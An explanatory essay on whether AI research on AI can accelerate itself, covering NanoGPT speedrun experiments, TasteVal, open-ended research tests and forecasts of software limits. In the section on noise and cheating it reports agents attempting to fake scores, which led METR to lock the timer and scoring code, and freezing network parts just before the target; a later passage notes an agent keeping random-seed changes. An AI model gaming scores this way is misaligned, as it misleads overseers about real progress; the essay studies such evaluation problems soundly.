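METR wants a problem that resembles research at the leading companies, has one well-defined score, and allows progress through steady work rather than rare breakthroughs. Researchers also need data on what human progress has cost and a cheap way to check results. Under METR's other criteria, the agent should not have trained on the problem or know about later solutions, and the starting code should not already contain much work by other agents.

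These last requirements conflict, because old code contains little work by AI but a recent model has probably read about the improvements that followed. METR started some early runs from a speedrun record set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements". METR excluded those runs from its main results and switched to a record from March 2026. No model showed any knowledge of the records that came after that one.

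Cutting off the models' internet access, as Prime Intellect did, removes only part of the problem, because their training data end at different dates. Newer models tend to have both more effective compute and more recent knowledge, so the slope for effective compute includes some of the effect of that knowledge and comes out too high.

Deliberate training on the problem would be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT, and Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI reports its own test on the speedrun. A secret problem would avoid this but would have no history of human progress for comparison. METR prefers to use several hard problems.

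Earlier work by agents distorts the slope in a less obvious way. Suppose that in the first invented example another agent had already made all the improvements the middle model would find, including all those the weakest model would find. The weakest and middle models would then achieve nothing, and the strongest would improve the code by 33% (1.60/1.20 ≈ 1.33). The first slope would drop from 0.06 to zero while the second stayed at 0.12, so the elasticity would seem to rise much more sharply than it does.

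### Noise and cheating

The same training code gives slightly different results each time it runs. An agent that tries a thousand useless changes and keeps whatever passes a one-in-a-thousand test should expect to keep one. Agents do search on this scale. The two in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. To guard against such false positives, METR reran every solution reported as progress at least 40 times. In its August test, Prime Intellect required the average of eight runs to beat the target by at least a small margin.

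The agents' results also vary, and two runs of the same model in the August test typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, a difference in efficiency of just under 2%. An error of that size moves the slope by less than 0.01 if two models differ tenfold in effective compute, but by about 0.025 if they differ only twofold, which is a lot when m and h are both around 0.06. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. Keeping the best run raises erratic models' scores most, so averaging all the runs would be safer for estimating ε.

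Some agents also raise the score without improving the training, which is known as reward hacking. After seeing agents try to cheat, METR put the timer and the scoring code where agents couldn't edit them. This prevents agents from faking a score, but they can still raise it with changes that are useless beyond this one target. For example, some agents froze part of the network just before it reached the target, which the contest's maintainer would have rejected as too specific to that target. If stronger models are better at finding such tricks, the measured slope will be too high, so an expert needs to review the changes as well as the scores.

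### Unknown effective compute and small problems

For closed models, positions on the horizontal axis are mostly guesses. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, and outsiders know even less about each company's algorithmic efficiency. If the true gap between two models on this axis is half the estimated gap, in orders of magnitude, the true slope is twice the measured one.

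One substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, so a tenfold increase is worth about 15 points. Inferring effective compute from the index assumes that better algorithms raise the index the same way more compute does. A developer could avoid converting index scores to effective compute by testing models of several sizes that it had trained with the same methods, because their effective compute would differ only because of their training compute.

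Researchers can test a change to a tiny model in minutes, but the efficiency that matters is that of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts layer normalisation with multi-query attention. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, helps small and large models alike. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, does little for small models and much more for large ones. A contest that uses small models could easily reject a change like multi-query attention, and it could also reward changes that fail at scale.

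Ideas from small problems can still be useful in large models. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Researchers would have to retest the winning changes at several sizes to learn how much of a measured slope carries over, and each larger size takes more compute. METR warns that results on easily checked problems could overstate AI's usefulness, because AI may do best on those problems.

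### Experiments with researchers and compute

Optimisation contests don't separate the effects of labour and experimental compute, which have risen together in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher achieves. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well.

| What the experiment changes | What it estimates |
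|---|---|
| Experimental compute, with labour fixed | How strongly progress responds to experiments |
| Labour, with experimental compute fixed | How strongly progress responds to researchers |
| Both together | Returns to a larger effort, and whether one input can replace the other |
| The capability of the AI that researchers use | The response of research effort to AI capability |
| The size of the training run used to test an algorithm | The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and how far it depends on scale |

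Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.3 times as fast, doubling the compute makes it 1.25 times as fast, and doubling both makes it 1.625 times as fast. The response of progress to total effort, λ, is the base-two logarithm of 1.625, or 0.70. Compute contributes 0.32 of this, so its weight in research effort, w, is 0.32/0.70, or 0.46. The first term of the condition still requires β, because r is λ/β. Researchers could estimate β by varying the starting code.

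Here the joint effect is exactly 1.3 × 1.25, as the formula with a constant w implies. If doubling both inputs instead made progress 1.9 times as fast, each input would speed up progress more when the other was plentiful. Adding AI researchers to a fixed supply of chips would then bring smaller and smaller returns, and w would rise as the number of researchers grew.

Randomising teams of people would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of using AI agents as the labour. The results might not apply to people, but the feedback loop depends on AI labour anyway. Surveying research managers would be cheaper still. A company could ask them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be opinions, but probably better informed than those of outsiders, because dividing budgets is part of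 their job.

The trial of AI capability has to compare a stronger model with a weaker one. Most studies of AI's effect on productivity compare researchers who have AI with researchers who don't, so they don't measure the effect of improving the AI. If an older model doubles a research team's output and a newer one multiplies it by 2.2, only the extra 10% is a response to the improvement in AI. To turn that 10% into an elasticity, researchers would also have to know how much more capable the newer model is.

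Ho and Whitfill would also separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms. One way is to train old and new algorithms each on both old and new data, then compare the four results. They add that testing whether improvements carry over to the largest scale would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

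## What the optimisation experiments have found

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a network with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a sample of web text falls to a set target. They can change the network's design, the optimiser and the code, but not the chips or the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up. METR used these records to estimate what human progress costs and compare it with what AI agents achieve for the same money.

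### What human progress costs

METR puts the cost at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They estimated that six of those records, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the contributors' discussions. The model's estimate was 10 hours for each 1%, but its estimates for the six records from the interviews were 37% too low. Correcting for that gives 16 hours, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour.

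These figures are rough and probably too low. For one record that took its contributor 40 hours, the AI model's estimate was about seven. The estimates also leave out research that contributors borrowed from published papers, and time spent thinking about the contest in general. One contributor put his general thinking at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported per record.

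The cost of a 1% improvement was only about $200 until around the 19th record, because contestants were mostly importing techniques that others had already paid to develop. After that it stayed roughly level while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, if researchers don't duplicate each other's efforts, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the work needed for a 1% gain by 2^β. A level cost therefore implies that β is close to zero, which would make the returns to research, r, extremely high.

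METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the data can't establish it even for this one. Estimates this rough could easily miss a 41% rise in cost during that doubling. Such a rise would make β 0.5 and, with λ at 0.6, would make r 1.2 instead of nearly infinite. The contributors said that good ideas had become harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

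### What METR's agents achieved

METR had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and try to shorten it. Each had 32 chips, five days and up to $10,000 to spend on experiments and on running the model. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made none. The logs for those last two showed progress, but it disappeared when METR timed their code again.

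The expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, was zero for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four. It depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

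In the lower two rows, the agents were making little progress by the time people caught up, so the horizon is roughly the agent's final gain multiplied by the human cost. In the top row, people overtook the agents almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Since $2,500 is probably an underestimate, the true horizons may be longer than METR's main figures.

Even so, the agents' gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people have put into the contest. METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little to the contest's progress. Its agents ran experiments wastefully, and METR expects better software to make the gains cheaper but not much larger. It did not test people working with agents, who might do considerably better than either alone.

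The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the official code. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. His favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the chips, which gained about 0.4%. A change like that saves time but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

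### What the results suggest about ε

The newer models did better, so m, the slope of efficiency against effective compute, is probably above zero. If Opus 4.8 has ten times the effective compute of Opus 4.1, which is only a guess, then m is log 1.015 / log 10, or about 0.006. Counting only the changes that were fit to merge, m is about 0.004.

The loop's elasticity, ε, is 1 + m − h, where h measures how much a generation's gain shrinks when it starts from better code. The study gives no single value for h because h depends on who improved the code. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, earlier human work doesn't change how an agent performs relative to people. If the cost for people to achieve a 1% gain also stays constant, an agent should gain about as much from code that people have improved as from the older version. That makes h close to zero and ε about 1.006.

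Now suppose the earlier improvements came from a similar agent. If Opus 4.8 started from code that already included its 1.5% improvement, it would find almost nothing more. Starting with code that is 1.5% better would therefore not improve the final code, so h is close to one and ε is only about 0.006.

The same measurements therefore fit an elasticity just above one or just above zero. The second case is closer to a loop without people, because each generation would inherit code that its predecessor had already improved as far as it could. The actual starting code was a mixture, since at least one of the earlier records was AI-generated. NanoGPT is also only one problem, and a developer could add up the gains from many. To measure ε, METR would have to run a newer model from the point where an older one got stuck.

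### Larger gains from easier starting points

The agents in Prime Intellect's August test had much more room for improvement. They could change only the optimiser and related settings, but their starting recipe needed 3,290 training steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. The table shows results for four of the 18 models. It gives efficiency as a multiple of the starting recipe's, assuming that each step takes the same compute.

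| Model | Efficiency after 24 hours | Best efficiency | Length of the run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.1 days | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 8.7 days | 82% |

The slope after 24 hours is 0.03 if Fable 5 has ten times the effective compute of GPT-5.5, and 0.07 if it has three times as much. Both slopes are several times higher than the estimate from METR's runs, which began from the best code then available.

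According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones got more out of them by experimenting more carefully. They tested borderline results several times and retried rejected ideas after the recipe changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late re-test saved 31 steps. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

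Access to other people's ideas may matter more than the choice of model. In Prime Intellect's experiment in May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read the latest public entries, and reached 2,950 and 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent made any improvement. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5 only got down to 3,234 steps. The May agents also had more time, more chips and some human guidance, so access to ideas may not explain the whole difference. If agents do need a steady supply of human ideas, AI research on AI could not sustain itself.

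The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy obtained a larger improvement with a system he calls autoresearch. An agent edited the training code of a small language model for two days, keeping only the changes that helped. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so they were not specific to the small model. Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, gives the training times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 hours after.

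Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, but the agent found things he had overlooked, such as a missing scaling factor in the network's attention mechanism. As Cunningham and Shetty note, it also kept some changes to the random seed, which don't make an algorithm better. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun. Some of the new gains came from changes to the architecture. Efficiency rose by 12% in the first round and 9% in the second, which doesn't suggest that the gains were about to end, although ideas from the speedrun helped with the second.

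In Google's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best. Google has reported that the system made an important piece of the training code for Gemini, its leading family of models, 23% faster in 2025. If that piece took 5% of the training time, for example, the whole run would become about 1% faster. Like GPT-5.5's data-loading code, the faster code saves time rather than operations.

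The largest speed-ups appear in AI companies' system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In Anthropic's test, a model has to speed up the training of a smaller model, and Claude Mythos 5 achieved a 69.61-fold speed-up, according to Data Science Dojo. That is about twice what people have achieved in the history of the NanoGPT speedrun. A gain this large is possible only if the starting code is very far from the best achievable. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips companies use to train large models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun itself, but the model has only one chip and less than a day to work.

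Models of similar ability could easily produce a 70-fold speed-up of slow code and a 1.5% speed-up of record-setting code. The second kind of test is more relevant to whether AI research would accelerate itself, because the developers of leading models have already made the obvious improvements.

### Choosing experiments

Training contests test several skills at once, including programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to isolate one of them, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs it. There are eight tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. The 24 human experts also used this agent, but had no AI help in designing experiments. Every attempt had 40 hours of computation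 on one chip.

The main measure is how much computation a model needs to reach the same score as the best expert on each task. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

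The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. The margin by which a model's last submission beats a naive solution has grown at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. For example, an expert's last 20 hours might raise the score by only 5%. A model that reaches the expert's final score in half the time counts as twice as efficient, even if it finishes with almost the same score.

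The slower measure is probably more relevant for estimating ε, because the next generation trains with the final result, though doubling a score is not the same as doubling algorithmic efficiency. The faster measure shows how much more models can get out of limited experimental compute, which could matter a great deal if chips are scarce.

The tasks also have a clear score that the model can check as it works, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. An older model, Opus 4.5, lost a similar proportion. This suggests clear scoring makes models look better without necessarily changing how fast they improve, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

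### Growth over time and growth per unit of effective compute

The elasticity implied by a doubling of experimental efficiency every three months depends on how much effective compute grew over the same months, so the doubling alone is not strong evidence for a high elasticity. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it rose by a factor of 1.78 every three months, and the elasticity of experimental efficiency to effective compute would be log 2 / log 1.78, or 1.2. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, the elasticity would be only 0.6.

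Jaffe and Sherburn plot efficiency against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it possible to correct for this. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index. By the conversion given earlier, 4.6 points correspond to about one doubling of effective compute, so the elasticity is about 0.98. The 95% range for the trend gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for the elasticity. For the period before December 2025, the same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.29.

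The jump from 0.29 to 0.98 is large, but the higher figure is based on less than a year of models, and the conversion from index points to effective compute is also uncertain.

This elasticity measures how much better a stronger model uses experiments. It also differs from ε, because that improvement still has to produce better algorithms. In Greenblatt's figures, experiments have a weight of 0.4 in research effort and r is 1.5. Multiplying these by 0.98 gives about 0.6, so choosing experiments better would supply a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. The rest would have to come from cheaper, faster or otherwise better AI researchers. All of this depends on whether tasks that fit on one chip resemble research at the leading companies.

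### Research without a score to improve

All the tests described so far give an agent a problem and a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a question. The questions came from two papers that were not yet public, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

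They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were close to the ones the authors had started with. But they dropped the most promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests and built their papers around weak negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

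The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human expert, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same model can therefore be close to expert level at improving a score and still fail badly when it has to decide what counts as an answer. Extrapolating from optimisation contests to all AI research is therefore risky.

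Two papers are a very small sample. Reviewer bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, especially as both papers broke the conference's page limit, but the reviewers did know that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A better reason for caution is that models have improved since. Opus 5.5 scores almost three times as high as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

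A more recent test suggests some progress, though it relies on AI reviewers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers by research agents. One reviewer considered all five good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting with lower standards than a main conference. The other was stricter and recommended none for the main conference. Both gave much higher marks for correctness than for novelty.

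It isn't clear how much the feedback loop needs novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal, and it found no genuinely new component in those or in the human experts' solutions. In both groups, most of the better entries combined known methods, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Over longer periods, inventions have made a large difference. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the Muon optimiser cut the NanoGPT training time by 21% in October 2024, about 14 times the best gain that METR's agents made. Muon's gain was larger partly because the code was much less refined then. METR estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much work for each 1% improvement as one that a contestant imports from elsewhere. If agents can combine known methods but rarely invent new ones, their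 progress will depend on how many useful combinations are left.

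## Why gains may run out: easy improvements and upper limits

Useful combinations of known methods can run out. In the apple-picking model that Cunningham and Shetty published in April 2026, people can reach all the apples, but agents can reach only the lower ones. Agents search more cheaply, so they pick the lower apples quickly and then make no further progress, however much more the developer spends on agents.

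### The agent's head start

Let p be the share of all possible improvements that an agent can reach. For each unit of money, people find improvements at a rate v_H and agents find the reachable ones at a rate v_A. If a developer spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of improvements still to be found is

remaining = p · e^(−v_H·x_H − v_A·x_A) + (1 − p) · e^(−v_H·x_H)

The first term is the remaining low apples, which either kind of spending reduces. The second is the remaining high apples, which only spending on people reduces. The exponentials mean that each additional unit of money removes a fixed fraction of the apples still within its reach.

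Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (v_A = 1 and v_H = 0.1).

| Units of money spent | Agent alone finds | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 63.2% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 86.5% |

The agent is far ahead at first, and people overtake it just after five units. That crossing is the expenditure horizon.

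At five units, one agent contributes about as much as one human team. Running the same agent for another five units raises the total only from 39.7% to 40.0%, because it searches branches that the first run has nearly exhausted, whereas adding a second human team raises the total from 39.3% to 63.2%. This comparison assumes that every agent has the same reach. Models from different companies might reach somewhat different branches, in which case a second agent would add more than the table shows.

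It is best to switch from the agent to people earlier, after spending 1.8 units, when the agent has found a third of all the improvements. Spending the other 8.2 units of a ten-unit budget on people brings the total found to 71%, compared with 63% if the whole budget goes to people. After the switch, people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per unit of money as they would have without the agent. Each generation of agents here brings a single jump in progress, whereas standard models of AI in research predict a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

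Cunningham and Shetty estimate only loosely how big the jump was in March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

Agents often stall in this way. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), AI agents repeatedly tried to improve another AI system by changing both its model and its harness, the software around the model. In 25 of the 28 valid runs that made any progress, the first gain was the largest. Late gains came when an agent first revised the harness and then retrained the model to suit it.

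An agent may stall before it reaches its limit. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve a training algorithm, but more than half of their submissions didn't change the learning procedure. Those submissions scored 0.126 on average, against 0.226 for the ones that did, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1. Some larger gains were apparently within the agents' reach, but most submissions didn't attempt them. Better instructions might get more out of the same model, although easier problems may partly explain the higher scores.

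### Two trees with the same number of apples

Consider two algorithms, each with 60% of its possible improvements still to be found, and suppose an agent can find 40% of all improvements (p = 0.4). People did all the work on the first algorithm and found easy and hard improvements alike, so an agent could still find 40% of what remains, or 24 percentage points. Agents did all the work on the second and found every improvement that was easy enough for them, so another agent of the same kind would find nothing.

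These algorithms would be identical in Jones's equation, which describes the state of knowledge with one number, A. The apple-picking model needs two, one for the remaining improvements within the agent's reach and one for those beyond it. Cunningham and Shetty show that their model can reproduce Jones's constant returns when only people search, but when agents search, their returns fall as they spend more. A value of r estimated from decades of human research could therefore be accurate for people but much too high for an agent that has already searched the code.

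The model is crude in other ways. It assumes that finding one improvement has no effect on the chance of finding another. In practice, researchers follow up promising leads, and a new idea often makes others possible. The model also assumes that progress depends only on thought, with no limit on compute for experiments.

### When the next agent can reach higher

In the second half of the post, Cunningham and Shetty let the agents' reach grow with each period, which represents one generation of AI. Agents find every improvement within their reach, since a developer will keep paying for their work until it stops being worthwhile. Once the total number of improvements found by people and agents passes a minimum, the next generation's reach rises in proportion to that total.

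A taller agent helps its successor only by finding improvements that a shorter one would have missed. Let f be the number of improvements per unit of height at the edge of the agent's reach, and let b be the height that each improvement adds to the next agent. One extra unit of height in this generation then adds f · b units to the next, so agents can sustain the growth by themselves if f · b is greater than one.

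If we measure height in doublings of ability, this is the earlier condition that each doubling must cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Suppose each improvement adds a tenth of a doubling to the next agent. If one more doubling of ability brings 15 new improvements within reach, the successor gains 1.5 doublings and growth speeds up. If it brings five, the successor gains half a doubling and growth dies away. The agent is equally good at research in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on how many improvements lie just beyond its current reach.

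The number of improvements per doubling can change without warning. Suppose there are 15 for each of the first six doublings above today's reach, and five for each doubling after that. If the next agent is one doubling better than today's, successive generations gain 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 2.9, 1.5 and 0.7 doublings, and the total levels off at 14 doublings. The fourth gain is the largest, and it carries the agents past the first six doublings, where improvements are more plentiful.

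Human research also reduces the number of improvements left for agents to find. If people have already found 40% of the improvements above the agent's reach, another doubling exposes 9 instead of 15, and f · b falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Those human discoveries have already made today's agents better and can't do so again. Nobody has found any of the improvements that are beyond human reach. There may be many of them, but we can't estimate the number from historical data.

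### Spurts from partial automation

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and harnesses, where testing an idea takes few resources, and worse at improving pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale can take many. Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit progress.

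AI may also improve only one of the processes that training needs, as in the two-part example of Cunningham and colleagues. If the compute costs of two processes simply add, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is the efficiency of the whole. Since 1/A can never be smaller than 1/A₁, A can never exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes.

Suppose A₁ is fixed at 4 and A₂ starts at 1, so the process that AI can improve accounts for 80% of the cost.

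| A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Share of cost from the improving process | Gain in A since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | – |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 2.67 | 33% | 33% |
| 16 | 3.20 | 20% | 20% |

The limit is an overall efficiency of 4, five times the starting level.

Acceleration ends well before that limit. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for accelerating growth in overall efficiency adds three terms, and the total has to exceed one. The first is the direct effect of A₂ on its own further progress, for example 0.5 if ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate. The second is the feedback through AI capability, which is proportional to the improving process's share of the cost. The third is negative, and allows for the fact that this share is shrinking. If the feedback would be worth 1.5 when the improving process was the whole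 cost, the total is

0.5 + 1.5 × share − (1 − share)

At a share of 80% this comes to 1.5, so growth accelerates strongly. The value falls to one when the share reaches 60%, and by then overall efficiency has only doubled. The remaining gain, a factor of 2.5, comes more and more slowly. Growth would accelerate again only if AI became useful on the other process too.

AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, according to Google's announcement, which METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes. The piece must therefore have taken about 5% of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%.

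### Ceilings

A process can also have an upper limit. If a kernel, the low-level code that does a calculation on a chip, already runs at 50% of the chip's peak speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Two successive 40% speedups would nearly reach that limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast such code with algorithms that have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

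Faster code of this kind may have contributed little to past progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* estimated that better systems code and related changes had made training up to 20 times more efficient. A commenter replied that the figure was about two, since large training runs use about the same share of their chips' peak speed as before.

Progress can also stall far from any known limit. The number of operations needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as n raised to some power, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven upper bound on that power since 1969. It fell from 2.81 to 2.38 by 1990. According to METR, the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of only 0.0024. The true value could be 2, so large improvements may still be possible even though no one has found them.

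### How far away are the limits of AI software?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimate that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research. They use human learning as an intermediate benchmark. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to take over AI research needs 10²⁸ operations to train, it learns about 4 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

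They then list reasons why human learning might itself be far from the best possible, and guess how much each is worth.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
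| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives the total of 6 to 16.

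The table's range depends heavily on its first row, which is based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for language models that recommends about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the network. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections and, at one experience per second for 30 years, only about 10⁹ pieces of data. By that rule, it has far too little data for its size, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. Without this row, the table's range would be roughly three to nine orders of magnitude.

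Every other row also assumes at least a threefold gain, so the method can't produce a low total. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains would be much larger than any on record. They say the biggest Epoch AI has found is a hundredfold improvement in three years, for matching GPT-2. Forethought's companion essay, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, suggests about 12 orders of magnitude from software, possibly more. That is well inside the range, but it adds only a little confidence because it comes from the same organisation.

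### The 60% and 20% forecasts

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for this distance, for r and for the initial speed-up from automation. In about 60% of them, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace took one year or less. In about 20%, at least ten years' worth did. They assumed that AI has already taken over all AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person, and that the supply of chips stops growing.

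The 60% figure depends less on r than it may seem. In the central case, automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, a year at that pace equals four years of ordinary progress even if it never accelerates. The three-year forecast mostly requires that progress doesn't slow too soon.

Fitting ten years of progress into one year is much more demanding. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years' worth is ten orders of magnitude, and the limits have to be at least that far away. Returns also have to stay high for most of that distance. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, the central estimate, it drops below one after a sixth of the distance. With the limit 11 orders of magnitude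 away, the acceleration would end after a roughly 70-fold gain. If r started at 2.4, the acceleration would last for more than half the distance.

Davidson and Houlden say that the straight-line decline in r is a guess. Returns might collapse far from the limit or hold up until software is very close to it. Davidson and Houlden also warn that earlier AI systems may make the easy improvements before AI can do all the research, which would make the explosion smaller. When they modelled this earlier progress explicitly, with a higher starting r and more distance to cover, the three-year probability hardly changed and the ten-year probability rose to about 30%. They put little faith in the exact numbers. I give the 60% estimate more weight than the 20% estimate, if only because it depends less on limits that nobody can measure.

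### How separate jumps can make a smooth curve

Progress can be rapid overall even if every generation stalls. Cunningham and Shetty expect the combined progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release models often and update harnesses between releases. People also use AI in their own research, and their discoveries give agents new things to improve.

Efficiency growth can accelerate even if each model runs out of improvements to find. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and quickly finds all the improvements it can. If the first model raises efficiency by 10% and each later jump is a fifth larger than the last, efficiency rises by 65% in the first year and 166% in the second. A test of any single model would still show sharply diminishing returns. Whether progress is speeding up depends on the sizes of successive jumps and the time between them.

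*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that almost every finding about what agents can't do concerns a model that developers have since replaced. Progress has so far continued past each predicted plateau, though one could still come, according to the paper. In mathematics, for example, AI tools can now help with harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared these tools to machines that can jump over the lowest walls and expected that after the next big advance "a few more will be breached". By August 2026, METR had listed an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale set for the 21st century.

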